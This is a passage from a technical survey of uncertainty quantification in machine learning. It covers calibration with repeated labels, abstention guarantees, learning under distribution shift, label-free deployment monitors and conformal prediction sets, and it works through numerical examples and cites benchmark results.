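
They call a predictor second-order calibrated if, among inputs it treats alike, its forecast equals the average true probability and its reported variance, V, equals the actual variance of the true probabilities. Their central theorem is that a model calibrated on pairs of answers is second-order calibrated on single answers, and that every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one such pair model. Second-order calibration implies that at least 95% of inputs with a given V have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of the forecast, which is 10 percentage points when V = 0.0005.

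This theorem assumes that the pair model is calibrated, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues remove the assumption by using a calibration set with two labels per input. Let f be the forecast, p the true probability, and y₁ and y₂ the two labels, written as 1 or 0. The product (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f) averages exactly (p − f)². Its average over many inputs therefore estimates how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, without anyone observing those probabilities.

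Barber's limit on intervals for single inputs doesn't apply here, because it assumes one label per input. With two flips per coin, the intervals can shrink slowly as the number of coins grows. In world A, with a forecast of 50% for every coin, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 35 percentage points with 10,000 coins and 11 points with a million. Like Barber's, these intervals cover 95% of inputs rather than every input.

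Johnson and colleagues tested the pair model on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. For each method, they compared the reported variance with the actual squared error, measured against the annotators' label frequencies and summed over classes. A harder version of the test added classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. SNGP is a type of network that accounts for distance from the training data.

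| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair model, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair model, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version while its reported variance stayed the same. The pair models' reports rose with their errors.

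The method also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π and asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned. They divided the probability of each statement by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as a first answer. The ratio was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.09 for a statement that the digit is seven, close to the 0.5 and 0.1 chances that these are true of a random digit. If the pair model is calibrated, the share of statements that the true source would never make is at most 1 minus the average ratio. The measured shares were mostly within this bound. However, some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements had ratios above 10,000. The network was therefore not calibrated, as the theorem requires, but the ratio still helped filter out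 false statements.

### What more than two labels add

Two flips per coin reveal the variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Now suppose instead that 36% of the coins are fair, 32% always land heads, and 32% always land tails. The average probability of heads is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16 in both cases, so pairs of flips can't distinguish them. Triples can't either, but four flips per coin can, because the chance of four heads is 32.8% in the first case and 34.3% in the second.

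Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the mixture of probabilities it outputs equals the mixture of true probabilities over all inputs that receive the same output. They prove that the total uncertainty of such a model splits into an aleatoric part, which equals the average true noise over those inputs, and an epistemic part, which equals the spread of their true probabilities. If we measure noise by 4p(1 − p), the total is 1 in both coin worlds, but it is all aleatoric in world A and all epistemic in world B.

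The theorem holds for any data distribution, but an exact match would require unlimited labels per input. With k labels per input and a yes-or-no question, the approximation adds an average error of at most 0.5/√k to the probabilities, or 5 percentage points for 100 labels. For the noise measure 4p(1 − p), two labels per input are enough. Under the general bound, estimating the noise to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 double-labelled inputs in each cell of inputs. For this measure, Hoeffding's inequality reduces that to about 740, because the average noise is twice the rate at which the two labels disagree.

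In their experiment on CIFAR-10H, they divided the photographs into 100 cells by predicted class and confidence. The average error in estimating the noise fell from 0.307 with two labels per photograph to 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. Photographs whose uncertainty was mostly epistemic tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight crops. People recognised these objects easily, so a better network could too.

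Repeated labels are not always available. A patient, for example, has only one outcome. The two labels must also be independent. If the second annotator copies the first, the labels agree too often and noise is mistaken for ignorance. The guarantee also applies to a whole cell, so it doesn't show which signs in the cell the network misreads.

### Bayesian networks, ensembles and sets of probabilities

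A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution starts as a prior and changes with the training data. The spread that remains in the network's predictions represents epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues trace the usual guarantee to Doob's theorem. If the class of models contains the true relation between inputs and labels, and the computation is accurate enough, the distribution concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. For a large network, engineers usually can't check the first condition or fully meet the second.

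The coin example shows how much the prior matters. Someone who starts out 90% sure of world A will still be 90% sure after a million coins with one flip each, because every result is equally likely in both worlds. A wrong model class can be worse because it can produce confidence in a false answer. Johnson and colleagues used two methods to fit a curve with fine wiggles. One was a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method with a prior over functions. The other was an ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Even with a large training set, both became confident in curves that missed the wiggles.

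These methods need only one label per input and can work well. In Ahdritz and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble estimated the noise about as accurately as calibration with two labels per photograph (errors of 0.308 and 0.307). Bengs and colleagues' argument also favours the Bayesian side, since it implies that anyone who wants a degree of belief about a single probability needs a prior. Huang's *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) develops better-calibrated Bayesian networks but still classes Bayesian learning as a "best-effort" method with only empirical reliability. Huang reserves the word "certified" for tools such as conformal prediction, which can make any trained model give a set of possible answers. Those sets become uninformative when the model is poor.

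Imprecise probability represents uncertainty by a set of distributions instead of a single one. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) applies it to simulated robots. Several networks predict how well a controller will perform from a given starting state, and the gap between the highest and lowest predictions measures the uncertainty. Sherlock, a verification program, finds the state with the widest gap, and the networks then train again with new simulator data from around that state. Finally, Sherlock computes the lowest prediction over the explored regions, and the method subtracts a safety margin from it.

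Performance is then guaranteed to exceed this bound with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, for every source of starting states in a stated family. Each source in the family draws a fraction 1 − α of its states from a fixed distribution over the explored regions and the rest from anywhere. The guarantee therefore allows for some distribution shift, as long as the real source belongs to the family. It doesn't certify that the gap measures ignorance, since all the networks can be wrong in the same direction.

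Huang uses sets of distributions to transfer calibration from a large model to a small one. For each input, the small model outputs a set that contains the large model's predicted distribution with a stated probability. The set may not contain the true distribution when the large model is wrong.

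## Abstaining with a bound on mistakes

Whatever makes a model uncertain, it can respond by declining to answer. Chow's rule is the best policy for someone who knows the true probability of every class. In the version that Rabanser gives, a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so it is worth answering exactly when

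p ≥ 1 − c

If an abstention is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the road-sign network should answer only when the most likely sign has a probability of at least 90%. But this rule requires the true probabilities, and Barber's theorem severely limits what anyone can guarantee about those for a single image. Applying the threshold to softmax scores is sensible and common, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on the number of mistakes. One can prove a bound by assuming that the right labelling rule is on a known list, or by counting errors on a calibration set.

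### Answering only when certain

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning requires every answer to be right. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner answers or abstains, and it receives the right label only after abstaining. It has a list H of hypotheses, which are candidate rules that give every input a label, and one of them is assumed to be exactly right. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its answers must be right, and the number of abstentions must stay below a bound that grows only polynomially with the size of H and with 1/δ. (If the answers are numbers, they must be right to within ε, and the bound may also grow with 1/ε.)

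*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a simple algorithm for yes-or-no labels. It keeps every hypothesis in H that fits the labels so far and answers when they all agree. Otherwise it abstains, receives the label and deletes the hypotheses that got it wrong. The right hypothesis always survives, so every answer is right. Each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

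Some problems need very few abstentions. If the answer is a noiseless weighted sum of n input numbers, n abstentions are enough, because the learner can calculate the answer for any input that is a linear combination of earlier ones. Other problems can need exponentially many. Suppose exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits is positive. A learner that always answers "negative" makes at most one mistake, but a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times (1,048,575 times for 20 bits), because any string it hasn't seen could be the positive one.

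Allowing one mistake on any list of hypotheses reduces the bound on abstentions to 2√|H|, or 2,048 for a list of 2²⁰. The learner now answers with the majority whenever at most √|H| hypotheses disagree with it. Each abstention then removes more than √|H| hypotheses, so there are fewer than √|H| abstentions before the mistake. After the mistake, at most √|H| hypotheses remain, because only those that disagreed with the majority were correct. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the general bound for k mistakes, (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For the same list of 2²⁰ hypotheses, allowing three mistakes reduces the bound to 128.

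Zhang and Chaudhuri also study the case where no hypothesis on the list is exactly right, but the best one is wrong on at most l inputs. They show that for some lists, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes. The guarantee of no mistakes therefore depends heavily on the list containing a hypothesis that is exactly right.

El-Yaniv and Wiener carried the same idea over to ordinary training in 2010, under the name of perfect selective classification. The learner gets m labelled examples, drawn independently from one source, and no labels after that. It answers an input only if all the hypotheses that fit the training data agree on it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of inputs on which it abstains is at most

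(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this is 7%. Any method guaranteed to make no mistakes, whatever the source, must also decline every input that this one declines. If two hypotheses fit the training data but disagree about an image, either could be true. The training data would be the same either way, so a method that answers would be wrong in one of the two cases.

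The bound is useless for infinite lists of hypotheses. Balsubramani describes a case from El-Yaniv and Wiener in which the inputs lie on two separate arcs in a plane, one positive and one negative, and the hypotheses are straight lines that divide the plane. Many lines separate the arcs perfectly, but the lines that fit a finite sample agree only inside two polygons whose corners are sample points. These polygons touch the arcs at finitely many points, so the learner abstains on practically everything. Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines. If a network is large enough to memorise its training images and one more, then for every possible label of the extra image, some setting of the weights fits all the training data and gives the image that label. A learner that required unanimity would then abstain on almost every new image.

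### Certifying a confidence threshold

The practical method doesn't assume a list of hypotheses, and it tolerates some mistakes. The network answers when its confidence score is above a threshold, and a calibration set bounds the error rate among answered inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* proves that this error rate stays within the target with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, as restated in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025). The method works with any score that ranks answers, so it also applies to a language model that may decline a question.

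Suppose an engineer fixes the threshold in advance, and the network answers 1,000 calibration examples without an error. If the true error rate among answered inputs were u, the chance of this would be (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

This is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which uses the exact probabilities of error counts. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of 3.9% for the same data. With ten errors among the 1,000 answers, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 1.7%. With no errors, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so certifying an error rate of at most one in a million would take about three million answered examples, all correct.

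Engineers usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one that lets the network answer the most inputs. The 0.3% bound then no longer holds, because one threshold among many may look good by luck. The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing δ by the number of rules tried, as with the intervals for many cells. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tried 315 rules, combining five scores with 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. Dividing a δ of 5% by 315 raises the bound for 1,000 answers without a mistake from 0.3% to 0.87%.

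Gogulapati's network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, was wrong on 7.1% of test images when it answered everything. Gogulapati used 1,000 calibration images and aimed for an error rate of at most 5% among answered images. When the score was entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes, the network answered 84.8% of test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. A score that combined the top probability, the entropy and the distance from typical images of the predicted class did worse, with an answer rate of 80.6% and an error rate of 2.21%. The observed errors are far below 5% because the bound allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

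With only 250 calibration images, the combined score couldn't certify 5%. Under the correction for 315 rules, even a rule that makes no mistakes must answer at least 171 images to certify 5%. The experiment used one network, trained once, so the comparison between scores may not generalise, although the certificates don't depend on whether it does.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, avoids the large safety margin by accepting a weaker promise. The method takes the lowest threshold at which the error rate among answered calibration examples is at most a target α. The guarantee then holds on average over calibration sets, where Geifman and El-Yaniv's holds for any one set with probability 1 − δ. How much it exceeds α depends on K, the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when someone removes a single example. For α below 50%, n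 calibration examples and an answer rate r, the average error rate among answered inputs is at most

α + 2(1 − α) · E[K] / ((n + 1) · r)

The published bound leaves out r, but the derivation requires it. With α = 5%, 1,000 examples, an average K of 5 and an answer rate of 80%, the guarantee is 6.2%. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the average K by resampling the calibration set, which makes the guarantee approximate.

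These guarantees don't specify how many inputs the network will answer, since that depends on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap between a classifier's performance and what a perfect ranking would achieve to label noise, the limits of the model, ranking mistakes, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order can't fix the ranking mistakes, because the network still answers the same inputs at any given answer rate.

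### When the source changes

A certificate based on summer images doesn't cover winter driving. Unlabelled winter images are easier to get than labelled ones, and they still show how the inputs have changed. Two theoretical models describe what a learner can guarantee with labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled examples from the new one. Both allow any change in the inputs. In their basic form, they assume that one unknown rule from a known class gives the right label in both summer and winter.

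Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning in 2020, where P and Q are the old and new sources. The learner produces a classifier and a selector, which decides for each input whether the classifier answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

- **Accuracy:** P(the selector accepts a winter image and the classifier gets it wrong) ≤ ε.
- **Acceptance:** P(the selector rejects a summer image) ≤ ε.

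In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), which Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2024, the learner accepts or rejects the whole winter data set. Its conditions, again with probability at least 1 − δ, are:

- **Accuracy:** if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of winter images.
- **Acceptance:** if the summer and winter sources are identical, the learner accepts.

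The acceptance conditions rule out learners that always reject everything. A learner may still reject every winter image if winter images look different enough from summer ones. No theorem could guarantee otherwise, because the summer labels may contain no information about snow-covered signs. The accuracy condition of PQ learning counts mistakes as a share of all winter images, so if ε = 1% and the selector accepts only 2% of them, half of the accepted images could be labeled wrongly.

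Goldwasser and colleagues showed that PQ learning is possible if the learner can call a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. That subroutine is NP-hard even for very simple classes of rules, so a fast version would also give fast solutions to many problems widely believed to have none. It remained unclear whether TDS learning, which seems to require much less, could be done without such a subroutine.

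### Turning a rejected data set into rejected images

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proved that, without assumptions about the sources, an efficient algorithm for either task yields an efficient algorithm for the other.

A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner, estimates the share of winter images that the PQ selector rejects, and rejects the whole set if that share is well above ε. Otherwise, the selector rejects few images, so the classifier can label every image with only slightly more errors.

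In the other direction, suppose a TDS learner looks at batches of m unlabelled images. If it nearly always accepts winter batches, its classifier is accurate on winter images, and the selector can accept everything. The difficult case is when it rejects at least 2% of winter batches. It rejects at most 1% of summer batches, so its verdict gives a little information about where a batch came from.

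Klivans and colleagues convert this into information about a single image. They start with a batch of m summer images and replace them with winter images one at a time. Over the m replacements, the chance of rejection rises by at least one percentage point, so some replacement must raise it by at least 1/m of a point. They then hold the other m − 1 images fixed and put a new image in that position. The learner's decision to accept or reject the batch now serves as a weak distinguisher, a test that does slightly better than chance at telling whether the new image is from summer or winter. With m = 1,000, its advantage may be only one in 100,000.

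Boosting combines many weak tests into a strong one, usually by giving more weight to the examples that earlier tests got wrong. The usual methods fail here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted images. It then provides a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted winter images, which may be quite unlike the real ones, and it provides no further test. Klivans and colleagues instead adapt a method from 2005, martingale boosting, that sorts images through a network of nodes. At each node, they run the TDS learner on the summer and winter images that arrive there. If it rejects, its weak distinguisher sends each image one way or the other, with summer images slightly more likely to go one way and winter images the other. Sorting stops at a node in any of these cases:

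- The learner accepts. Its classifier then answers the images in that region.
- Hardly any summer images arrive. The selector rejects the region, which adds little to the share of summer images rejected.
- Hardly any winter images arrive. Any answer will do, because it affects few winter images.

An image that never meets one of these conditions keeps moving until the last level, where its position identifies its source with high probability. A drift of about 1/m per level takes more than m² levels to distinguish from random movement. The nodes therefore divide all possible images into regions, and the selector and classifier together satisfy the PQ conditions up to a constant factor. The running time is polynomial, but the construction has more than a million levels for m = 1,000, so it is impractical to run and is useful mainly for transferring impossibility results.

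### Hardness, even for a single neuron

A halfspace is the set of inputs for which a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so a single artificial neuron can represent it. Researchers already had strong evidence that PQ learning of halfspaces is intractable, and the new proof extends this to TDS learning. Learning any class of neural networks that includes single neurons is at least as hard.

The evidence starts with *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), which showed that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, which requires avoiding nearly all errors of one kind, such as false positives. Suppose the true rule is a DNF formula, which labels an input positive if it meets every condition in at least one of s lists. One of those lists covers at least 1/s of the positive inputs and no negative ones. A reliable learner for single lists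 must therefore find a rule about as good, and boosting can combine such rules into an accurate classifier for the whole formula. So a fast reliable learner for single lists would give a fast learner for DNF formulas, which researchers have sought since 1984. Single lists are halfspaces with a reasonable gap between positive and negative inputs, so requiring such a gap doesn't make the problem easier.

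Klivans and colleagues also show that TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces without distribution shift. Nobody had found a polynomial-time method for learning an intersection of even two halfspaces.

These hardness results all depend on unproven assumptions. A proof that DNF formulas are hard to learn would imply P ≠ NP, which was still open in early December 2026. Kalai and Kanade cite a result that DNF formulas are hard to learn if no fast algorithm can refute random k-SAT formulas, meaning prove that a long random list of logical constraints has no solution. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-found algorithms that disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by solving 3-SAT faster than it allows. Those algorithms aren't known to run in polynomial time, so they don't contradict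 the assumption about random formulas. The evidence that intersections of many halfspaces are hard to learn comes from cryptographic assumptions, which are harder for outsiders to judge because the two companies said in December 2026 that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The hardness results still seem to be well-supported conjectures.

They also concern the worst possible source of training data. Real photographs may be much easier, but nobody has described them mathematically well enough to prove it.

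### Ways round the hardness

As a workaround, Klivans and colleagues let the learner request the label of any point before it sees the new data, which gives a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces. For a halfspace through the origin, the learner draws random points in all directions, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. This average points in nearly the same direction as the true weights. The learner then answers only inputs that lie far enough from its estimated boundary that the small error in direction can't change the label. If too few training inputs lie that far away, it first stretches the space so that more do, and it repeats the process on the inputs still undecided.

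This gives a stronger guarantee than PQ learning requires. With high probability every answer is right, and the learner needs no data from the new source. But it must be able to obtain the label of any point it chooses. With camera images, many of those points would be arrays of pixels that show no road sign, which a human annotator couldn't label.

Another way is to assume that the training inputs have a known structure, such as a bell-shaped distribution or strings of bits that are all equally likely. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, first fit a classifier to the training data and then remove suspicious test inputs in rounds:

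1. Among the inputs that the classifier labels positive, search for a low-degree polynomial that is much larger on average in the test data than in the training data.
2. Find a cutoff that far more test inputs than training inputs exceed.
3. Reject every input above the cutoff, and repeat, doing the same for inputs labelled negative, until no such polynomial remains.

Each round removes a larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, so the total share of training inputs rejected stays below a chosen limit η. The accuracy proof requires every rule in the class to lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average gap on the training data is small. After filtering, the gap is also fairly small on the remaining test inputs, which limits how far the error can grow.

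Earlier methods needed the average squared gap to be small, a much stronger requirement. For DNF formulas with s terms on d random bits, the new method reduces the running time from about d^√s to d^O(log² s). For rules that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold, it reduces an exponential running time to a polynomial one.

The guarantee gets worse if no rule fits perfectly. Suppose the best rule for both sources is wrong on 0.1% of training inputs and never on test inputs. With η = 5%, the bound on test errors can be as high as 4%, because the method divides training errors by η. Goldwasser and colleagues found simple cases in which some loss is unavoidable. If the best rule in these cases is wrong on a fraction λ of training inputs, every PQ learner must have an error rate or a rejection rate of at least the order of √λ, which is around 10% for λ = 1%.

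*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The learner has recordings of an expert's actions in one environment. In the new environment, it has only a record of what the expert encountered, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. The learner follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops as soon as any of several others that also fit would act differently.

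The method needs few of these other policies, and the number doesn't depend on how long the drive lasts. Suppose someone draws 100 of them and the expert's true policy independently from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the true policy is the first of the 101 to depart from the learner's is at most 1 in 101. The true policy isn't a random draw, but a game-theory argument gives a way to choose the 100 that works whichever fitting policy is the true one. The method bounds the harm from mistakes before stopping, but it doesn't ensure that stopping is safe, and stopping on a motorway may be dangerous.

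### Detecting failure without labels

Some practical monitors for deployed networks also rely on disagreement between models. Like a TDS learner, such a monitor judges a whole batch of inputs, whereas an out-of-distribution detector judges each input separately. The monitor should raise an alarm when accuracy falls but ignore harmless changes, and it has no labels with which to measure accuracy.

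Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M. Its network has a Bayesian last layer, which provides a distribution over outputs. For each batch, D3M samples many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual answers. It first does this for many held-out batches from the training source. In deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's highest rate is among the top 10% of those recorded. If the source hasn't changed, about 10% of batches should trigger an alarm.

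They tested D3M on three changes of data source that are known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer set of photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, and images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. The table shows how often D3M and an earlier monitor, Detectron, raised the alarm.

| Data | Monitor | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
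| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| New CIFAR photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| New CIFAR photographs | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Lymph-node tissue | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Lymph-node tissue | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Detectron did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and has to train more models while the system is in use. D3M needs neither, which matters for a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device. However, D3M's detection rate varied widely between runs. On the heart-disease data with 50 inputs, the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points.

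Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients of other ages, accuracy clearly fell and D3M detected it.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful changes and does not flag harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the change and the true labels. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no monitor without labels could detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stayed the same. The monitor can also miss a failure if all the alternative predictions are wrong in the same way. This is a concern for D3M because its alternatives differ only in the last layer and mostly agree, so Nguyen and colleagues had to add randomness to the predictions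 to get enough disagreement.

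## Prediction sets that contain the right answer at a stated rate

When a network abstains, the user gets none of what it has learned about the input. A network that can't tell a 50 speed limit sign from an 80 may still give "stop" almost no probability, and a driver could use that information. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, makes any classifier return a set of labels instead of a single label. The set contains the right label at a rate the user chooses, such as 95%, for any network and any data distribution.

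### Score, quantile, set

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, starts from a trained network and a calibration set of n labelled examples.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits input x. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax probability of y.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each calibration example and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For an error rate α, let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
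3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 1,000 examples and a 95% target, 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so q is the 951st smallest score. If that score is 0.6, the set contains every sign with a softmax probability of at least 40%. An image with 93% for "stop" and 5% for "give way" gets the set {stop}. A 99% target uses the 991st smallest score, which might be 0.97. The set then contains every sign with a probability of at least 3%, so the same image gets {stop, give way}.

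The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Since the network never trained on any of these examples, their 1,001 scores are exchangeable too. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, base the proof on ranks. If no two scores are equal, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The set contains the right label exactly when that rank is 951 or lower, so

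P(the set contains the right label) = 951/1,001 ≈ 95.005%

Ties can only raise this figure. The proof doesn't depend on how good the network is, so a terrible network has the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger.

The probability averages over calibration sets as well as new inputs. For a particular calibration set of 1,000, the true coverage usually lies between 93.6% and 96.3%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that their own calibration set gives at least 95% coverage can use the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st.

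### The size of the set as a warning

A set with one label indicates confidence and a long set indicates doubt. But the 95% coverage rate doesn't apply to the single-label sets on their own. If half of all images got the full list of ten signs and the other half got one sign each, a tenth of the single signs could be wrong and coverage would still be 95%. Sets can also be empty when a network's accuracy exceeds the target, because the method can then reach the target without answering every input.

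*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that any method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction with some score. It also shows that the score that gives the smallest sets on average is 1 divided by the true probability of the label. This score ranks labels in the same order as 1 minus the true probability, so the softmax score would be optimal if the softmax probabilities were correct.

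Split conformal prediction can't use its calibration examples to train the network. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both training and calibration. For each candidate label, it adds the new image with that label to the data, refits the classifier, and keeps the label unless the new image's score is among the highest. The ranks are still uniform as long as the refitting treats all the examples alike. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so this method requires refitting the classifier 1,000 times per image.

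Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, made full conformal prediction practical for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They refit only a final linear layer, which would take about 500 seconds per image with ordinary training. A faster solver reduced this to 0.33 seconds, and adding a quick conformal step that first discards unlikely labels reduced it to 0.03 seconds. For a 90% target, the quick step may exclude the right label up to 0.5% of the time and the full step up to 9.5%, so the total error is at most 10%.

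The experiment used 16,000 labelled ImageNet images and was repeated with 50 random draws. The "no refitting" rows are for unmodified CLIP, with all the labelled images used for calibration.

| Target | Method | Coverage | Average labels per set | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No refitting | 90.0% | 2.8 | 28.9% |
| 90% | Split | 90.0% | 2.3 | 36.9% |
| 90% | Full, with discarding | 90.3% | 2.5 | 46.7% |
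| 95% | No refitting | 95.0% | 5.5 | 15.0% |
| 95% | Split | 95.0% | 4.2 | 20.1% |
| 95% | Full, with discarding | 95.4% | 5.7 | 27.9% |

The full method gave more single-label sets but also more very large ones, so its average set was larger than the split method's. Its main advantage was more consistent coverage. At the 90% target, its coverage was at least 89.5% in every draw, while the split method reached that level in 85% of draws.

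The formal guarantee doesn't cover the fast solver, which estimates one stabilising term from the calibration images alone, so it treats the new image differently. On ten other datasets with only four labelled images per class, the fast solver's average coverage fell to 88.2% for a 90% target. Recomputing everything for each candidate gave 88.3%, so the fast solver was not the cause. The theorem rules out such a shortfall when everything is recomputed, so presumably some other part of the experiment breaks the symmetry that the proof needs.

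The size of the sets depends both on how often the top answer is right and on how low the right label's probability falls when it is wrong. Without refitting, CLIP was right on 68.7% of ImageNet images and needed 5.5 labels for 95% coverage. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu also tested an older network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet-V2, a different collection of photographs in the same categories. It was right 69.1% of the time but needed 12.3 labels.

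### Why coverage can't hold at every input

Suppose 90% of images are taken in daytime and 10% at night, and the sets contain the right sign for 99% of the daytime images and 59% of the night images. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. The guarantee holds even though 41% of the sets for night images leave out the right sign.

Ideally, prediction sets would have 95% coverage at each exact input, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Conformal prediction provides marginal coverage instead. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 showed that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every data distribution if exact inputs never repeat. In August 2026, Tibshirani and colleagues derived this result from the theory of hypothesis tests.

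A prediction set can be seen as the list of labels that a statistical test fails to reject. For each candidate label, conformal prediction attaches the label to the new image and tests whether the 1,001 examples, including the new one, still look exchangeable. Coverage of 95% means the test rejects the right label at most 5% of the time. Small sets require a powerful test, one that usually rejects a label picked at random.

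Now take one exact image, x₀, and imagine a second data source identical to the real one, except that the label of x₀ is equally likely to be any of the ten signs. Conditional coverage must hold for this source too, so at x₀ the test can reject a random label at most 5% of the time. But x₀ has no chance of appearing in the calibration set, so calibration data from the two sources look the same. The test must therefore be just as weak under the real source. Each sign has on average at least a 95% chance of being in the set, and the expected size of the set at x₀ is at least

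0.95 × 10 = 9.5 labels

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the figure is an average of 950 labels per set. A method that ignores the image can match this by returning all 1,000 labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. If the answer is a number instead of a label, the expected length of the set is infinite.

The argument resembles the one behind Barber's theorem, but this bound applies even when every label is certain.

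Conditional coverage is possible under strong assumptions. The textbook interval for linear regression has it if the relation is linear and the errors follow a bell curve with constant spread, but nobody has a comparable model of photographs.

### Between the average and the single input

An engineer can calibrate separately within each of a few non-overlapping groups. If 100 of the 1,000 calibration images show night scenes, the threshold for night is the 96th smallest of their scores. Coverage at night is then at least 95%, though the prediction sets are usually larger than before. Each group needs at least 19 examples for a 95% target, because with 18 the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label.

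Guaranteeing coverage for every possible group above a certain size is much harder. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, cite a proof by Barber, Candès and colleagues that any method with this guarantee needs sets about as large as those of a trivial method, which raises the overall coverage target. For example, with 99.5% overall coverage, misses make up at most 0.5% of inputs, so even if they all fall within one tenth of the inputs, the miss rate there is at most 5%.

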